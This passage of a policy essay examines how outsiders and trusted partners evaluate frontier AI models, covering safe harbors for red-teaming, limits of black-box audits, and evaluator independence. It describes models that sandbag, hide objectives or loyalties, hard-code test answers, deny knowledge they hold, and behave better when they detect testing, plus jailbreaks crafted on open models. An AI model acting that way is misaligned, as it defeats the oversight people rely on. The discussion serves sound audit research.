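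The researchers who studied Grok had an unusual advantage, however, because the model published its pictures on a social network, where they could collect thousands without prompting it themselves. Most AI conversations are private, and the publishers suing OpenAI needed about 19 months and a court order to get a sample of ChatGPT conversations. Prompting Grok directly would also have been legally risky, because in many countries it is a crime even for researchers to make sexualised images of children. Even when posts are public, a platform can obstruct the people who study them. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into this same problem.

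The counts also did not show why Grok's safeguards were so weak. Vergnolle cites internal documents that reportedly show Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, which outsiders could not have learned by prompting Grok. Ofcom has used its formal powers to gather information from X. Public evidence helped draw attention to the problem, but leaks and legal powers were needed to find out who was responsible.

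### Terms of use and safe harbors

The terms that every user accepts commonly forbid attempts to get round safeguards, so testing a product can breach them. The company can then ban the tester's account or threaten to sue. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that fear of such reprisals deters researchers who act in good faith. They thought companies' own programmes for researchers were a poor substitute, partly because the programmes are not independent.

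Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two commitments. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbor protects those researchers' accounts from suspension. The technical one is harder to provide, because a researcher testing a safeguard and a criminal trying to defeat it may type the same words. Anthropic's allegation about 24,000 fraudulent accounts shows why a company might want to ban accounts before investigating them. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies could offer a transparent appeal, or that an independent body, such as a university, could vet researchers in advance, which is another way to vet people without letting the developer choose them.

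In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues examined what happens after someone finds a flaw. Software security has established routines for reporting bugs, but AI has few equivalents, even though a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. They proposed standard flaw reports, rules of conduct for testers, disclosure programmes that cover harmful behaviour as well as security bugs, and a shared system for passing reports to every affected developer.

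Developers have adopted some of this. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have promised not to retaliate against good-faith evaluators, which is close to a safe harbor. But the promise seems to apply to evaluators the company has chosen to give access under the Code, so it may do little for outside researchers who only have a subscription. In 2025, OpenAI also stopped its systems from banning the UK institute's testers. This amounts to a technical safe harbor for one partner, but researchers without such an arrangement still depend largely on the company tolerating their testing.

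### What queries miss

Legal protection would let more people test, but it would not change what they can learn from queries. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) explains that there are so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss rare failures such as backdoors. It also notes that asking the model to explain its answers is not much help, since the explanations often don't match how it reached them.

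Outsiders also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, a tester may not know whether the refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. The difference may not matter to customers, but it matters if the weights are stolen, because the thief could run the model without the filter.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might suspect that a model gives different answers to conservatives and liberals. If the auditor can only query the model, they can only collect answers and check whether any look biased. Access to activations also lets them train a probe to detect the user's politics. If no probe can do this, the model probably lacks the information it would need to tailor its answers, which is stronger evidence against sycophancy than a set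 of unbiased answers.

Conversely, a model can hold information that it denies having. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) studies models that keep secrets. In one example, chosen for its clarity, a user asks the model to state the user's gender. The model answers that it has no information, but its activations carry strong signals for "female".

Companies have argued that outsiders don't need access to a model's internals. Google, for example, told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated, but concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive.

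Outsiders can also get some of the benefits of white-box methods. Anyone can download an open model, use its gradients to construct an attack, and then try that attack on a closed product. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way. Public testers are therefore better at finding jailbreaks than their access would suggest, but this method is much less useful for finding flaws that only the closed model has.

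### What 10,000 clean answers prove

According to Casper and colleagues, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. With some generous assumptions, the size of the remaining uncertainty is easy to calculate. Suppose a tester sends a model *n* independent queries, drawn from the same mix that real users send, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

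*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 10,000 queries, the bound is about 0.03%. The true rate may well be zero, but the test can't rule out 300,000 failures in a billion similar queries.

| Queries without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion similar queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
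| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

A model's 300,000 failures would be a disaster if they were useful answers to would-be attackers, but only a nuisance if they were bad restaurant tips. The same arithmetic applies to a trusted partner who only sends queries, so early access on its own doesn't help with this.

Sampling is much better at finding common failures than at ruling out rare ones. According to CCDH's figures, about 1 in 200 of Grok's images appeared to sexualise a child. A random sample of 600 images would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one.

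The bound is only as good as its assumptions, and real tests often violate them:

- The queries may not be independent. If the tester sends 100 prompts 100 times each, and some failures depend on the prompt, the test really covers 100 cases. Up to about 3% of prompts could still cause failures.
- They may not resemble real use. Short questions in English say little about long conversations in Hindi.
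- The tester may overlook failures. If the grading catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.06%.
- The company may change the model during the test.

Attackers are a bigger problem, because they don't choose prompts at random. A jailbreak like the one the UK institute found for GPT-5.5 might never appear in a billion ordinary conversations and still work nearly every time for someone who knows it.

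The calculation also fails if the model can tell it is being tested. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that when a model recognises tests and suppresses bad behaviour, the absence of failures is no longer strong evidence of safety. More queries of the same kind would only make the result look more precise. The paper recommends checking for this with probes, which on a closed model require access the public doesn't have.

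### Searching for planted flaws

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's hidden flaws, so it is hard to know what an audit has missed. To test audits, researchers plant a flaw in a model and see who finds it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in how its training scored it. Four teams with different kinds of access then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another auditing exercise in 2025, some models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, and auditors could not identify them with black-box access alone. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits could not detect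 a model's hidden loyalty when the auditors didn't know whom it favoured, but checks of the training data found the planted examples.

The AuditBench results point the other way. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a slight bias towards one country's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

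With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It used a second AI model to write many varied text snippets, which the target continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations did worse. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained harder not to confess, they lowered it by three to four percentage points, apparently in part because the agent followed false leads from noisy readings.

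This is evidence against the idea that more access always produces a better audit, but it does not show that public access is enough. The three most successful tools needed controls that ordinary chat products usually don't offer. One had the model continue raw text, another supplied the first words of the model's answer, and the third made the model write the user's side of the conversation. They count as black-box tools because they work only with text. A member of the public with a normal account is closer to the 35.5% result. A developer could offer these controls to many more people without exposing activations or gradients, so this may be the easiest way to improve outside testing.

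The result also depends partly on the auditor's skill. The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model, and often misused its tools. One target model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers. A tool that reads the model's internals found features related to programming test cases, but the agent still asked generic questions and missed the cheating. A better auditor might have followed up on those features. Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

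Deep access has a clearer advantage in measuring the most a model could do. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) suppressed hazardous knowledge in versions of a small open model, then tried to recover it by changing either the prompt or the model itself. On 64 of 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning methods recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt-based methods. On 60 of the 65, fine-tuning also did at least as well as a private attack from the UK institute.

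A test that uses only prompts therefore gives a lower bound on the worst a model can do, and the true figure may be much higher. The experiments used versions of a single model, so the gap could be larger or smaller for a leading model. Fine-tuning can also exaggerate what a customer could achieve by prompting. When Che and colleagues used their results to predict the worst prompt-based attack, adding data from modified models improved the correlation only from 0.77 to 0.83. Fine-tuning tests matter most where someone might steal the weights or where the company lets customers retrain the model, because an attacker could then fine-tune it too.

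### Where public access runs out

With public access alone, outsiders can show that a released product does something harmful and whether a fix has worked. Where the outputs are visible, as on X, outsiders can also show how often the harm occurs. For harms like these, giving deep access only to trusted partners doesn't reduce accountability much, provided that researchers can test without fear of a ban or a lawsuit.

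Members of the public can go much further with open models, because they can read the activations and fine-tune the model without anyone's permission. The AuditBench team, Che and colleagues, and Lamerton and Roger all relied on open models. The public needs the developer's trust only for what the developer has not released, such as training data and internal records.

Outsiders can learn less about closed models, especially before release. The public never had access to Mythos Preview or to the research prototype that helped break into Hugging Face. Public testers also can't see how a company's staff use its models or whether its monitoring works, both central questions in METR's pilot.

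Testing what a model can do without its safeguards is a subtler problem, because a public test may give a misleading answer. In the hypothetical biology case, careful outsiders could all reproduce the published score and become more confident in it, even though the helpful-only version would have scored much higher.

Public testing is weakest on the questions that developers most want to reserve for trusted partners. If a partner reports that an unreleased model is safe, the public can't test that claim until the model is released, and by then the company may have been using it internally for weeks.

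## Whether evaluators who need the developer's consent stay independent

When the public can't check an evaluator's report, it has to rely on the evaluator's independence. An honest evaluator might go easier on a developer than it should, because the developer decides whether the evaluator works on its models. This worry is more realistic than falsification, since no public evidence suggests that an AI evaluator has falsified a finding to please a developer.

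### How dependence could weaken scrutiny

A company can influence the result by choosing the evaluator, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five competent evaluators would give different estimates of a model's risk on a 100-point scale, scattered around the truth with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the company chose among them at random, the published estimate would be right on average. If it could foresee their estimates and picked the evaluator with the lowest one, the published estimate would be 11.6 points too low on average. If it could only guess from their past work, with a correlation of 0.5 between its guesses and their estimates, the published estimate would still be 5.8 points too low on average.

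The company also helps decide which questions the evaluator asks. For example, METR and Redwood Research agreed to leave the quality of OpenAI's safeguards out of their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. An evaluator can answer a narrow question very well without examining a more important one.

Self-restraint is harder to see because nobody has to demand it. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back next year has a reason to drop a minor criticism or soften a comparison, and may not notice doing so. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations affected smaller decisions in its four-company pilot. Psychological research from the 1990s and 2000s suggests that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, which is a concern for evaluators who have desks at the company.

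A developer's control over publication can influence an evaluator's report even if the developer never uses it, because the evaluator may write the draft to avoid a veto. The developer can also end the relationship and find another evaluator, while the evaluator would lose access to one of only three or four leading developers, and so to much of what it studies.

Better contracts can deal with vetoes and redactions. They do much less about who gets the next invitation.

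### Polluting factories and their auditors

The best causal evidence on this comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must hire and pay private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

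- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

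Near the end, engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants under the usual system, where the auditors did not expect it. There, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. The reform cut such false readings by about 80%. The regression results also give a rough idea of how many violations the regulator heard about:

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
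|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit, according to the engineers | 44% | 39% |
| Readings above the limit, according to the auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Reported violations as a share of actual ones | About 35% | About 86% |

The false readings also tended to fall just below the limit. For one air pollutant, auditors under the usual system reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% of plants in that range.

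Gujarat already had safeguards that looked sensible. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid an average of only 24,000 rupees for an audit, while doing one honestly cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

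Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants that had not chosen them. The reform therefore seems to have changed how auditors behaved, not merely attracted more honest ones. Plants also polluted less under the reform, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up.

### What carries over to evaluators who take no payment

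METR accepts no money from AI companies, so it has no fee to lose, and no company can pay it too little to do the work properly. But plants in Gujarat had power over their auditors because they both set their fees and chose them, and refusing payment doesn't stop an AI company from choosing its evaluator.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform support each other. Without random assignment, for example, repeating the readings would give auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately, because those hoping for more work would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. The prospect of access to the next model could influence an unpaid evaluator in the same way. The researchers introduced the changes together and could not measure the effect of each, so the trial can't show how large that influence would be or whether refusing payment is enough to keep an evaluator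 independent.

The 29% figure is probably far too pessimistic for today's AI evaluators. Auditors in Gujarat sent their reports to a regulator that barely read them because it assumed they were unreliable, whereas METR publishes under its own name for readers who include rival experts. But an engineer could return to a factory within a couple of weeks and measure the same smoke. A judgement based on confidential evidence, such as METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, is much harder to repeat. The trial is more useful for learning which arrangements matter than for estimating how often AI evaluators mislead anyone.

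### Meta's 2020 election studies

Social media research is a closer parallel, because the outsiders wanted access and took no pay. In 2020 Meta began a joint project with outside academics on how Facebook and Instagram affected users around that year's US election. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project for three years. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews with members of the two teams before describing the project to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

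Wagner concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that it had "independence by permission" and should not be a model for others. The academics controlled the study design and the interpretation of the results, but Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds and would not let them test new features that might make the platforms less polarising. Meta also limited the project to scholars already connected with Social Science One, an earlier Facebook research partnership, so it had arguably vetted them in advance.

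Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them handle the raw data. The academics working with Meta declined, to avoid any financial tie to the company, although Meta paid for the research itself. They therefore had to watch Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen. METR's arrangement at Anthropic, with employee-like access but no salary, is meant to avoid this trade-off between access and financial independence.

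The project also casts some doubt on the idea that partners volunteer information that an order could not extract. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to mention anything the academics had not asked about. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data after all. Another team in the project had a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. He saw no holding back on questions about methods.

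Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its staff recommended starting with the experiments that changed what users saw, which they thought least likely to find large effects. Experiments are also quicker to analyse, which was a good innocent reason to start with them. But the first four papers produced many headlines suggesting that Facebook was not to blame for America's political divisions. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*, Meta's Nick Clegg wrote that the studies added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Both the academics and *Science* disagreed with this account of the work. Wagner pointed out that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause.

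The academics replied that they had the final say over the papers' conclusions, as University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook’s Algorithm Is ‘Influential’ but Doesn’t Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say* records. Wagner's own account supports them on this, and University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views* notes that he found Meta mostly kept its promises. Meta even postponed Clegg's statement when the academics objected to its timing. Their reply is convincing about the conclusions but doesn't address Wagner's main criticism, which the University of Wisconsin-Madison quotes as "Meta set the agenda". A researcher can control every sentence of a paper without controlling which papers are possible. Some people involved in the project also warned against copying it, according to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model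 for research on big tech?*

The work was also slow. The first papers appeared almost three years after the election, and Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues published another in May 2025. A similar delay would make an AI safety evaluation nearly useless for decisions about the model it covered.

### Errors in the company's data

Social Science One had a more basic problem, because the data Facebook gave its researchers was incomplete. The very large dataset covered the links people shared and viewed. In September 2021 The New York Times reported that the US figures included only about half of Facebook's US users, those whose political leanings were clear from their activity. The researchers had understood that everyone was included. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed the gap by comparing the dataset with a report Facebook had published. Facebook called it a technical error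 and apologised, but researchers had already spent many months on work that used the flawed figures.

The researchers could not see that half the users were missing, even though nobody had interfered with their conclusions, and this could have happened without bad faith. AI evaluators run the same risk when they rely on a company's list of incidents or its statements about training. Giglietto found the error because a second source existed, which is a good reason for companies to publish overlapping figures even when a partner has seen the originals.

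The company's own definitions can also be a problem. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a critique addressed to two members of the 2020 project, objects to academics relying on platforms' classifiers and categories, which makes their findings hard to replicate. Similarly, an AI evaluator who counted misbehaviour using the developer's own monitoring system would miss anything that system failed to detect.

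Researchers have since found ways to study some questions without the platform's consent. Joshua Tucker, who had helped lead the academics in the Meta project, welcomed an experiment that reordered the posts in people's feeds without needing the platform to run it (Tucker and Allen, 2025, *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*). That experiment did change how people felt about the other political side. It doesn't contradict the Meta studies, because it tested a different intervention, but that intervention was closer to the kind of new design that Meta had declined to try. This approach depends on something outsiders can reach, in this case the user's screen, so it would work for an AI product's answers but not for an unreleased model.

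### The European right to platform data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act makes part of this access a legal right. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator with a question about "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children. The regulator checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. If it approves the application, the platform must provide the data. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

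| | Meta's 2020 studies | EU data right |
|---|---|---|
| Who admits the researchers | Meta, from people it already knew | A public regulator |
| Who proposes the question | Both sides, within Meta's limits | The researchers, within the law's list of risks |
| Who can refuse data | Meta | The regulator decides, after hearing the platform's objections |
| Who prepares the data | Meta | The platform |
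| Publication | Academics control the conclusions | Researchers must make their results public, free of charge |

The platform can object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. It must then suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides. Security and trade secrets can therefore justify changing the terms of access, but the company doesn't get to choose the researchers.

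The data right doesn't cover AI models as such, and handing over a dataset is less risky than giving access to a model without safeguards. The platform still prepares the data, so an error like Facebook's could happen again, although a company that breaks the rules can now be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. But the right lets researchers bring their own questions, whereas outside experts under Article 92 of the AI Act work on the Commission's. An academic who suspects a problem doesn't first have to persuade the company or the Commission to investigate it.

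### The testing dispute of 2026

In 2026 both the British and American government testers still relied on developers to grant access voluntarily, even though public money and official standing might make them less vulnerable than a nonprofit. Politicians also had a say in that access.

On 2 June President Trump signed an order that led to a voluntary scheme for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete, but did not disclose the text, the measures it would use or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The next day officials met leading technology companies, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp,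 Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported some of the details.

More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, says that officials had shown it to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. According to CBS News, it was still secret on 10 September. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge whether the tests were demanding, while some of the companies facing them had seen the rules.

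On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked for British testers to wait for an American review. It cited a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, which the companies had launched two days earlier.

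Stan adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, that its stated aim was to secure American systems first, and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The senior official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy may also explain why the institute never received Mythos 5.1 before release. When Anthropic announced that model, it said it was working with the US government to widen access, but it declined to comment on the request.

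The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October. The Straits Times said neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters. Britain's AI minister said publicly that pre-release access would continue.

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House from the American testing agency, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who had reportedly been helping to manage the centre for six months. If both reports are right, the office that asked companies to withhold models from Britain's testers was also helping to run the American centre.

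In November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to answer informally to a White House office. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), bases this claim on two unnamed former government officials. The centre's other difficulties are better established. It had no permanent director, it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

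The evidence for these events is uneven. The White House announced that the framework existed, and Anthropic announced that it was limiting Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. The request to hold models back is well supported, since officials in both countries confirmed it, though anonymously. The account of the new reporting lines comes from unnamed sources, and no report shows that anyone has altered or suppressed a particular finding. Some people also told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. But when a tester no longer publishes, outsiders cannot see whether political pressure has changed its findings.

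The British institute's experience is more useful for judging trusted access. Britain had no legal right to demand access to new models, so the institute needed the companies' agreement, and the companies had to weigh granting it against the wishes of their own government.

### Why partners may be more independent than this suggests

A developer that wants to reassure customers, governments or its own staff gains little from a report by an evaluator whom everyone considers lenient. Wagner thought that Meta's researchers worked with outside academics mainly because they wanted others to take their research seriously. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors competed for business from plants that wanted leniency. METR depends on donors and expert readers who mostly want rigour, so a reputation for leniency would do it serious harm. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report in May and received deeper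 access later in the year, which is at least consistent with this.

Reputation is a weaker check on things readers can't see. Experts can spot a weak argument in a published report, but they can't tell whether the evaluator agreed not to ask certain questions. A company may also care more about a wider audience than about experts. Wagner worried that people who only occasionally follow the news might see a headline that independent researchers had cleared Facebook.

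Having several evaluators also helps. It is harder for a company to drop four critics unnoticed than one, and evaluators who disagree in public show what the others missed. This protection is weaker if they all need the same company's goodwill, because they then share a reason to be careful about criticizing it. A mixture would be better, with some evaluators inside the company and others, such as Simula, using only published material.

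Legal power to compel access doesn't guarantee independence either. Carmen Segarra, a bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, secretly made recordings there before it dismissed her. ProPublica and This American Life published them in 2014. The recordings suggested that examiners with ample legal power over Goldman Sachs were reluctant to challenge it. The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations, but a review it had commissioned in 2009 had already found its supervisors too deferential to banks. Inspectors may want a job in the industry later, or may adopt the views of the people around them. An AI regulator that hires from a handful of companies would face both risks.

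When an evaluator becomes too friendly with a company, the problem can be easier to fix if the evaluator is a government agency than if it is a partner that needs the company's consent. A legislature can replace the agency's leaders, demand its files or give the work to someone else, and the company still has to let the next inspector in. With a partner, the company has no reason to complain about the friendliness, and nobody else has the power to replace the partner.

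### Remedies short of compulsion

Assigning evaluators at random would be the most direct way to limit a company's power to choose them. Developers could agree in advance to accept any evaluator drawn from a list vetted by an independent body, and to object only on stated security grounds. Each field would need its own list, because a specialist in biological risk can't replace an expert on deceptive models. With two or three qualified groups in a field, the draw would not be very random, but the company could at least no longer reward its favourite.

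The regulator in Gujarat required the plants to take part, however, whereas AI developers could leave a voluntary scheme. A voluntary scheme would still be an improvement, because a company would have to publicly leave the whole scheme to avoid one difficult evaluator. Insurers or government buyers could make leaving expensive. But the trial supports assigning evaluators whom firms can't refuse, and it provides little evidence about how a voluntary scheme would perform.

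Pooled funding would matter most to groups that can't raise money as METR can. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and the fund could pay evaluators a fixed rate whatever they found. The rate would have to cover the cost of the work, since Gujarat shows what can happen when it doesn't. Evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole. If developers could cut the budget after a bad year, evaluators might avoid conclusions that hurt every company, so developers should commit money for several years at a time.

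A second evaluator could also repeat a random fifth of the first evaluator's tests on the same model and interface. For benchmark results, this would cost little and would catch careless work as well as leniency. For reports based on judgement, the second evaluator could read the redacted evidence and say whether it supports the published conclusion. Both evaluators would still need the developer's approval, though not each other's.

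Publishing the terms of each evaluation is the easiest of these measures. Each report could state who chose the evaluator, who paid, what was out of scope, who could cut or block the text, and whether anyone did. METR already discloses much of this, and OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts. A standard form would let readers compare evaluations and allow for the pressures on evaluators, though it would not remove those pressures.

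Disclosing when companies refuse or end evaluations would fill a bigger gap. Companies usually say which evaluators tested a model, but not which ones they turned away, and in METR's pilot a company could have left without anyone disclosing it. A public register could record each evaluation's question and terms before it starts. If no report appeared, people could ask why. The academics in the Meta project registered their studies in advance for a similar reason, to stop anyone from changing the plan after seeing the results.

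The register should also list requests that a company refused and access it ended early, with a broad reason for each, such as security, cost or government instruction. Some entries would be misleading, because companies will have good reasons to refuse many requests and a campaigning group could file hundreds to make a company look secretive. Limiting the list to requests from vetted evaluators would avoid most of these misleading entries. In September, such a register would have shown, without a leak to Politico, that the British institute had not received certain models and whether the reason was the institute's security or a request from Washington.
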